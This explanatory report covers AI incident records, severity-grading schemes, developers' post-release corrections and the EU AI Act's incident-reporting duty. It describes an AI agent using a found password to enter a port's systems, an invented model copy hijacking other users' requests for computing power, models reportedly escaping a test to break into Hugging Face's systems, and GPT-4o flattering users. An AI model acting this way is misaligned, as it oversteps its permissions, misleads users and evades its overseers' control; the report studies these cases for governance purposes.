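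So the harm grew by about two thirds while the rate of harm fell by nearly half. These figures are rough because they extend one company's data to every chatbot. The failure rates also come from conversations that OpenAI had picked out as challenging, so the true rates are probably lower. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave their conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell a probability of only 58.6%. Still, a claim that danger is rising requires this kind of calculation and cannot rest on a chart of incidents alone.

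The OECD notes on AIM's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but it doesn't give a rate of harm, because the denominator is the amount of AI news rather than the amount of AI use.

The dates of entries can also mislead, because some incidents are added long after they happen. On 21 September 2026, the newest entries on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included a knife attack in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. The attack took place in October 2024, but editors added it when the case came to trial. A chart of entries by the month they were added would therefore put the attack in the wrong year.

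### What the records leave out

Press articles rarely contain the technical detail that other developers could learn from, and some do not name the companies involved. Richards and colleagues studied 962 AIID incidents and found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of them. Four fifths of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, which people can post anonymously. An article about a faulty product may also name its maker but not the general-purpose model the product uses.

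Few records show what happened after an incident. Even the low response rate to the editors' invitations overstates how much companies explained. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, that editors had tagged as responses, and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Most were remarks to journalists or reactions from other people, such as parents and legislators. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. In these five statements, the companies promised to improve but did not detail what they had learned or would change.

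Incidents in which a single organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Being easy to identify evidently put little pressure on these companies to explain themselves.

### What listed companies tell their investors

Publicly traded American companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could in principle supply some of what the press leaves out.

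Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this. They took the 1,389 AIID incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months. The results were:

- 4 incidents that a filing specifically identified
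- 3 for which a filing mentioned only a lawsuit or another legal consequence
- 278 for which filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm
- 22 for which they found nothing related

When they reviewed the three legal cases, they moved one into the first group, bringing that group to five. The general language was often very broad, and it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. As a check, they read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing their search had missed.

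Two of the four original cases had cost a great deal of money. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-assisted business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The numbers are too small to show that financial losses, rather than harm, lead companies to disclose incidents. Filings disclosed 2 of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla graded as severe and 4 of the 215 that they graded as limited, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that did not disclose an incident did not necessarily break the law, because many of these incidents may not have mattered to investors.

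Allmendinger and colleagues applied an easier test to a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. They checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk at all, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. For half of the incidents, it had not. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as a car crash, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. No particular person can sue over disinformation, which may explain why companies don't treat it as a financial risk.

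Companies have become better at listing what could go wrong in their filings. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But only about 1% of the incidents led to an incident-specific change in a filing, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2%. Both studies also leave out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

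### How the nuclear industry grades events

A collection with thousands of entries is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell which ones matter most. Nuclear power has had a common scale for this since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Its main purpose is to let officials tell the public quickly how bad an event is. Level 0 means no safety significance. Above it are seven levels:

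- 1, anomaly
- 2, incident
- 3, serious incident
- 4, accident with local consequences
- 5, accident with wider consequences
- 6, serious accident
- 7, major accident

Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The clearest example is releases into the air, which raters convert into an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine. Level 5 corresponds to hundreds or thousands of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), level 6 to thousands or tens of thousands, and level 7 to anything larger.

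Raters separately grade harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radiation inside the plant, and failures of "defence in depth", the layers of safety measures that should stop one fault from becoming an accident. The highest grade counts. The defence-in-depth grade measures potential harm. In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation, and the event received a 3, the highest grade possible for a near miss. A near miss can therefore outrank an event in which a worker received too high a dose, but it always ranks below an accident.

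The country where the event happens assigns the grade, often before it has the facts. In March 2011 Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, while the French regulator publicly put it at 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 within a week of the earthquake and to 7 in April. Two competent authorities had applied the same criteria and disagreed by two levels, a factor of about a hundred on this scale. The scale also stops at 7, so Fukushima has the same grade as Chernobyl, although it released perhaps a tenth as much radioactivity.

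An AI severity scale could borrow the separate grade for failed defences. The tenfold steps would be harder to copy because they depend on quantities, such as radiation, that instruments can measure. Deaths and financial losses can also be graded in steps of ten, but there is no obvious unit for comparing a leaked mailbox with a wrongful arrest.

### How security teams grade software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades software flaws rather than events. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated high and 9.0 or above rated critical.

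The rater answers a fixed set of questions. Can an attacker use the flaw over the internet, or only by touching the machine? Does the attacker need an account, or need a user to click on something? If the attack works, how much could the attacker read, alter or shut down? A formula turns the answers into a number. The company that makes the software often does the rating, and analysts at public databases have often added their own scores.

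The basic score measures only the harm a flaw could do, so a flaw that nobody has exploited can score 10. The score also doesn't account for how many computers run the software, so a flaw in an obscure program can score as high as one in a widely used program. Raters can adjust the score for known attacks and for conditions in their own organisation, but many published scores don't include these adjustments. FIRST tells users that the basic score measures severity, not risk, because risk also depends on how likely an attack is.

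Fixed questions have not made raters consistent. A team led by Julia Wunder asked people who work with CVSS to score a set of common flaws, and later asked 59 of them to score the same flaws again. Of these, 68% gave a different severity rating the second time. They were rating well-documented flaws with questions that experts had refined for nearly twenty years, which is more than raters of AI incidents usually have.

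### How the OECD and MIT grade AI incidents

The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has five levels, from hazard to disaster. On a form like this, the person who reports an event judges its severity first, and an authority may revise that judgement later. Each country decides for itself what "serious" means, so two authorities could grade the same event differently without either making a mistake. This would make agreement between raters hard to test.

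The five levels also mix two kinds of judgement. The first two, hazard and serious hazard, concern harm that could have happened, and the other three concern harm that did. Reading all five as a single scale would rank an agent that nearly shut down a power grid below a chatbot that cost one customer $50. An older set of labels in the AI Incident Database avoided this problem by giving actual and near harm the same grade. "Severe", for example, covered cases in which a small number of people died or almost died, so the label didn't show whether anyone had died.

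The most detailed ratings come from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It began as a proof of concept, which Mylius (2025) presented in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* on the AIID's blog. A language model reads the reports in the AIID and rates each incident, because rating by hand would take too long. The categories come mostly from a list of harms by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* left severity to a future version, so the MIT project had to write its own scale.

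The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. An incident can rate high for privacy and low for physical harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version of the data with ten kinds of harm and three ratings for each: direct harm, indirect harm, and severity inferred by the rater from other information about the incident. The ratings only rank severity, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

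"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. A severe incident described in a short article could therefore receive the same low grades as a trivial incident described in full. The version with 30 ratings does include notes on missing information and a confidence rating, which a careful user would check first.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports on one page that the language model's ratings agree with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. On another page, *How is AI harming us?*, it reports that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. The first claim is hard to use until the article appears, because it gives no figure for how well the experts agreed. People who label AIID incidents by hand have often given the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the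 records are incomplete, so a program could agree with experts as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable.

### One intrusion, graded by actual and potential harm

Another invented case shows how much the schemes can differ. A freight company uses an agent, built on a released model, to answer customers' questions about deliveries. A customer asks when a container will arrive. The agent finds a port operator's password in an old shared file, logs in to the port's scheduling system, reads the arrival time and logs out. It changes nothing, though the account would have let it reassign ships and cranes. The customer gets a correct answer, and the port's staff notice the login ten days later.

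| Scheme | Grade by actual harm | Grade by potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| INES, by analogy | 0 | 0 to 3, depending on which safeguards were left |
| CVSS | None, since it grades flaws | Probably high or critical for the exposed password, none for the agent's behaviour |
| OECD framework | Below an incident, unless the login itself violated someone's rights | Serious hazard, if the agent could plausibly have stopped the port |
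| MIT tracker | Negligible in most or all categories | No separate grade |

Graded by actual harm, this incident is barely worth recording, because the port only has to change a password and spend an afternoon checking its logs. A reporting duty that depends on death, injury or serious damage would not apply. But the low grade is largely a matter of luck. The agent went past a limit that any human employee would have understood, and the outcome doesn't show whether it would have stopped at reading.

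The weakness of grading by potential harm is that the result depends on the rater's imagination. A rater who assumes enough further bad luck can grade any login as a potential disaster. The port's own security staff might imagine a week of idle cranes, while the developer, which would have to explain itself, might imagine very little. Raters can limit this problem by counting the remaining safeguards, as nuclear raters do. If a human dispatcher has to confirm every crane movement, the agent was still a long way from stopping the port. Raters can also use the FDA's test for medical devices, which is based on what would likely happen if the malfunction occurred again.

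Keeping both grades is better than combining them, because the average of "negligible" and "serious" is roughly "moderate", which describes neither what happened nor what nearly happened. The same choice will arise for the severity scores in recent American federal plans.

### Reversibility, numbers, copies and causes

Two grades still leave out things that a person deciding how to respond would want to know, including whether the harm can be undone. The veterinary clinics that lost 60,000 records had them back within days. At the port, the agent changed nothing, but some of the harm may be permanent. If it also read a list of other companies' cargo, the port cannot make that information secret again, and copies may remain in the logs of the freight company and the developer. Version 4.0 of CVSS has an optional field for whether a system can recover after an attack, but it does not affect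 the score.

The number of people affected also needs its own entry, because one incident can involve one person or a hundred thousand, as in the self-harm entries. The version of the MIT data with 30 ratings has fields for this number. These fields cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that its scale leaves such harms out.

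A count of the people in one AI event can also miss most of the problem, because thousands of copies of a model may be running at once and they tend to behave the same way. Suppose that in one task out of 100,000, the model behind the freight agent uses a password it was never given. A deployer that runs 500 tasks a day would expect to see this about once in seven months, and would reasonably call it a freak event. If all deployers together run ten million tasks a day, it happens a hundred times daily. A nuclear plant's operator can learn most of what matters about an event by looking at one reactor, but the freight agent's first-day grade should change once the developer has searched its logs for other cases.

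How far the problem spreads depends in turn on its cause, which may be uncertain for weeks. At least three causes would leave the same trace at the port. The model may tend to use any password it comes across, in which case every product built on it is affected. Or the freight company may have told its agent to use whatever logins it found in the shared folder, which would limit the problem to one customer. Or an attacker may have planted an instruction in the old file, and could do the same elsewhere.

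Raters should therefore record their confidence in the cause alongside the severity grade, without letting it raise or lower the grade. If they gave lower grades when the cause was uncertain, the least understood failures would get the lowest grades, and probably the least investigation.

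## Choosing a response after release: plans and practice, 2023 to 2025

Once someone has graded an incident, the developer has to decide how to respond. Before 2023, most research on severe AI risks dealt with tests before release, and developers had little public guidance on what to do if those tests missed something. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives a detailed plan for this, based largely on how security teams respond to cyberattacks. The plan was written with catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, but much of it would also work for smaller incidents. It covers only models that run on servers the developer or a partner controls.

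### From limits on some users to shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list 20 deployment corrections in five groups:

| Group | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from training it further, train away a dangerous skill, restrict how far it can act alone |
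| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions, cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve |

A developer can combine these responses. For example, it might cut off the public but keep access for an approved list of emergency services and power companies whose own systems would fail without the model. O'Brien and colleagues treat rolling back to an earlier version mainly as something to offer customers who lose the newer model, and do not list it as a separate response.

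The right correction depends on the cause of the incident. Blocking accounts works well when a few people are misusing a model, but it would not have helped the veterinary clinics that lost their records, because their staff had made an ordinary request.

### Preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering

The plan has four stages. In the first stage, preparation, the developer works out how its model could cause severe harm, what evidence would call for a response, and who may order one. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer has evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

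Customers need to prepare too. Those in critical fields should have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict the model at short notice. Otherwise an uptime guarantee could pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model.

The second stage is monitoring and analysis. Staff retest released models, screen their inputs and outputs, and follow reports from users, outside researchers and the press. They sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, approved activity such as security tests, and false alarms.

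In the third stage, execution, the developer alerts the relevant authorities and other companies, judges the severity, and then contains and repairs the problem. For example, it can close the account of the person designing a pathogen. If that person has already circulated the design, it is too late to contain this incident, but wider limits can still prevent the next one. A repair may mean retraining the model, which takes time and needs testing because it can cause new faults.

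The last stage is recovery and follow-up. The developer decides whether to restore the model, ideally after outsiders have tested the repair. It notifies customers and may owe some of them refunds. It also investigates the root cause, including why it missed the problem during preparation.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented emergency. A week after release, a model starts answering many requests with irrelevant material about biology. A user has asked one copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and that copy has hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power. Once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. Those users keep getting strange answers, and by 5 a.m. the security team concludes that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults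 the response plan and shuts the model down without further approval. Without a plan that gave the leader this authority, the team might have lost several hours looking for someone who had it.

### Customers, competitors and published weights

Developers can have strong reasons not to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either of them yet. A model that thousands of companies have built into their products is much harder to withdraw, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. Customers may also leave for a competitor, whose model could have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers might share such losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do.

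Too many false alarms are also a problem, because staff stop taking alerts seriously and automatic systems may withdraw a model unnecessarily. But people can be too slow to respond. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

A developer's options are most limited when it has published a model's weights. Account blocks, caps and filters run on the developer's servers, so they have no effect on a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. Most large-scale use runs on cloud companies' computers, so it would matter if those companies refused to host a dangerous model, but people could still run it on their own machines. If a business partner holds a copy of the weights, the developer needs an agreement that the partner will apply corrections too.

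Published weights can also cause trouble for developers that never publish their own. In another invented scenario, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a different company's filters, and that company has to withdraw its model completely.

### Weighing harm against cost

With so many options, a developer needs some way to choose. A simple cost-benefit test is that a correction is worth making when

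probability of harm × size of harm × share of harm averted > cost of the correction

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. The cost should include customers' losses as well as the developer's.

In the following invented example, a developer learns that criminals may be using one feature of its released model to prepare an attack on payment systems. The attack would do $500 million of harm. All figures are per week, and the last two columns show the harm averted minus the cost.

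| Correction | Share of harm averted | Cost | Net gain if probability is 2% | Net gain if probability is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit unverified accounts | 45% | $1.5 million | $3 million | $43.5 million |
| Remove the feature | 60% | $14 million | −$8 million | $46 million |
| Withdraw the model | 95% | $70 million | −$60.5 million | $25 million |

At 2%, the expected harm is $10 million a week. Limiting unverified accounts averts $4.5 million of that for $1.5 million, while the other two corrections cost more than the harm they avert. At 20%, the expected harm is $100 million and all three corrections avert more harm than they cost, but removing the feature has the largest net gain. Withdrawing the model would avert another $35 million of harm for an extra $56 million.

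A drastic correction can pass the test and still be the wrong choice, so a developer should ask what each further step adds. On these figures, limiting accounts is worthwhile once the probability exceeds about 0.7%. Removing the feature becomes the best choice at about 17%, and withdrawing the model at 32%.

### Where the test strains

A developer will rarely know whether the probability is 2% or 20%. Sometimes it only needs to know whether the probability is above 17%. If it thinks 2% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 11%, so limiting accounts is the best choice. But a new kind of failure has no history on which to base even a rough estimate, and counts of news stories can't replace that history. The size of the harm is often just as uncertain. If the attack could do $5 billion of harm, the threshold for removing the feature falls to 1.7%.

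Irreversible harm is difficult to include in the formula. The formula gives the same weight to a theft that banks can refund and a permanent loss of the same estimated value. A developer that withdraws a model by mistake can restore it the following week, but nobody can make a published pathogen design secret again. This is a good reason to be more cautious when the harm would be permanent, though the formula does not specify how much more.

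Rollbacks have a similar limit. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, points out that restoring an earlier version may not be enough if the agent has already changed other systems. Someone then has to reverse those changes separately, where that is possible. The paper recommends identifying irreversible actions before switching on a new version and controlling them more strictly.

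Much of the harm and some of the cost fall on people outside the developer. Suppose the probability is 20%, but the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. It would then count only $10 million in expected harm, the same as in the 2% case, so it would limit accounts and keep the feature. A developer that ignores its customers' losses may also withdraw a model too readily, for example to avoid bad publicity.

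Waiting for better evidence can be worthwhile, and the developer can limit accounts at once while it investigates. If 2% and 20% are equally likely, doing nothing for a week gives up an expected net gain of about $23 million. Compared with removing the feature, limiting accounts for that week costs only $2.5 million more if the probability turns out to be 20%, and saves $11 million if it turns out to be 2%.

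If half the criminals could switch to an equally useful downloaded model, each correction would avert only half as much harm. At 20%, limiting accounts would then gain $21 million and removing the feature $16 million, while withdrawing the model would lose $22.5 million. This is a legitimate argument for a milder response, but it is also convenient for the developer, and if every developer relied on it, none would act.

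Finally, the developer supplies most of the numbers and benefits from a mild response. In this example, it could keep the feature by estimating the probability at 15% instead of 20%. Its staff might sincerely believe the lower estimate, and an outsider would find it hard to prove them wrong.

### Should developers fix their triggers in advance?

One way to limit this kind of reasoning is to decide beforehand what will trigger a response. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level of capability and it could not put adequate protections in place. The promise concerned a model's capabilities rather than the behaviour of a released model, as the 3% limit in the invented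 emergency did, but the reasons for fixing a trigger are much the same in both cases.

People can set a trigger calmly, before they know what they will lose by acting on it. A computer can apply it within seconds. If the trigger is public, outsiders can check whether the company kept its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, gives some evidence that such commitments work. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards) than they would otherwise have been, because it got many departments to work towards the same goal.

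But Karnofsky also argues that rigid commitments are a "double-edged sword", because they make it harder to do the wrong thing later but also harder to do the right thing if the rule was badly chosen. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertain state the "grey zone" and expects developers to be in it for a long time. He thinks a company that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

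Anthropic replaced the promise in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), criticised the company for abandoning a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise its policy, and that escape clauses for competition were part of the idea from the start. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Whoever is right about the original wording, outsiders get limited protection from a trigger that the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome.

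Triggers are probably most useful when harm spreads quickly and staff can measure it directly, as with a sudden rise in failed responses. They are least useful when staff can measure only a rough sign of the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic ones, which would make false alarms less disruptive. The thresholds in the payment example follow the same pattern, rising from 0.7% to 32%.

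Software companies often release a new version to a few users first and withdraw it if it performs worse than the old one by a chosen margin. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how well this works for machine-learning models when the data are changing at the same time. It proposes testing different margins by experiment, whereas companies have tended to set them by custom.

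### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is one of the best-documented corrections of a released model. The updated model flattered users. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

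Most of the tests before release had looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations found no cause for concern and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company's safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although its researchers were studying related problems.

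Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update despite the favourable numbers. They released it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

A larger trial might not have helped, because users can like being flattered. OpenAI had used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it believes probably made the problem worse. A simulation in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* shows how a larger trial can fail to help. When the evaluation was optimistic enough, a naive rule for accepting updates accepted harmful ones in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, and it did no better with 80,000 samples than with 5,000.

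The correction came within days:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

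By then, many people had complained publicly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the chatbot had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI could reverse the update with little disruption because it controlled the servers, the previous version still worked, and few customers could have come to depend on an update that was only a few days old. Even a modest probability of serious harm would therefore have justified the rollback. It was also sensible to make a quick change to the system prompt before the full rollback, much like limiting accounts while investigating. But the rollback could not undo the effects of any advice that people had already acted on.

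A fixed trigger would have helped only if someone had measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for it and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence rests on judgement and other metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

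OpenAI's explanation also improved. The programmer Simon Willison had called its first statement "relatively thin". He compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good engineering report after a service failure (Willison, 2025). However, OpenAI wrote both statements itself, and neither includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

### What developers now promise

Developers' published safety policies give more guidance on whether to release a model than on when to withdraw one. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 8 of 12 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) had conditions for halting deployment. Magic, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had none. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted promises to stop if dangerous capabilities appeared before the company had protections ready. Such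 a promise might not apply to a fault like GPT-4o's, which had little to do with dangerous capabilities. In December 2024, an article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release.

OpenAI has since described its process in more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may learn of an incident from automatic monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. They grade it, contain it, look for the root cause and check whether they must report it. These steps closely resemble those in the 2023 plan. But the grades and procedures are in an internal response plan. The framework's section on incidents gives no deadline for containing an incident and doesn't specify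 which failures would lead to a rollback, so an outsider could not use it to judge whether OpenAI had responded too slowly.

The framework does require OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If the company monitored those conditions after release, they could serve as triggers.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the adjustment doesn't raise the overall risk.

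A threshold is also of limited use if nobody has decided what to do when a model crosses it. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to "Critical" capabilities, the highest level, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached that level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had already reported that the company was rewriting the framework and had paused a large training run.

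Anthropic relies more openly on judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. The comparison is qualitative and covers only catastrophic risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. Outside review is compulsory only in some cases, such as when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

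The policy still contains some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The pause applies to new releases, so it does not break products that customers have already built.

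## The European Union's reporting duty, 2024 to 2026

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and developers cannot change it as they can their own safety policies. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission, the rules apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is located.

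### Which models pose "systemic risk"

The duty to report covers only models with "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act's *Article 55* page defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on these models.

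Because this definition would be hard to apply to any particular model, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools.

The threshold is becoming outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the rules would bind about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement published with the code in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures of capability, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. If neither happens, a small staff may have to read reports about many models that are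 far less advanced than the leading ones.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article gives no deadline in days.

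The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious disruption in how critical infrastructure is managed or run, if nobody can reverse it
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
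- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut repaired overnight might not count, even if it affected many homes. The part on fundamental rights does not include the word "serious", so, read literally, it could cover a hiring tool that discriminated against a single applicant.

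All four parts require harm that has already happened. That would probably exclude both the veterinary clinics' lost records and the freight agent's login at the port, unless the login infringed someone's rights.

The word "indirectly" is especially hard to apply to general-purpose models, because a person or another program usually comes between the model's output and the harm. If a nurse gives a patient a dangerous dose that a model recommended, most people would accept that the model indirectly led to the harm. But suppose a criminal uses a model to polish an email that tricks a hospital employee into giving up a password, then shuts down the hospital's laboratory, and a patient dies. On a wide reading of "indirectly", the developer would have to report this death, along with many crimes in which its model played a small part. On a narrow reading, the criminal's decision breaks the chain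 of causation, which would exclude much of the misuse that makes these models a systemic risk.

The EU's code doesn't specify how large the model's contribution must be. It repeats "directly or indirectly" and calls for a report once the developer suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", which lowers the certainty a developer needs. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, includes the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

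It is also disputed whether cyberattacks must be reported, because the four parts do not mention them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) considers it unclear whether OpenAI had to report this, since the attack arguably caused none of the listed harms. It adds that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An intrusion can damage property or violate data protection rights, but that depends on what the intruder finds, so two equally alarming escapes could have different legal consequences.

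### Does the duty cover models in testing?

The Hugging Face attack began in a test, which raises a second legal problem because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover such testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a testing environment.

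There are good arguments that the reporting duty also covers incidents before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from "the development" of their models as well as from their use. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though legislators probably had planned trials in mind, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape would qualify. The code also commits developers to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law, so a developer that has not signed it could still rely on the exemption.

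### Deadlines and contents of a report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, defines "without undue delay" as a number of days. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

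The code's ninth commitment, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a different deadline for each type of harm:

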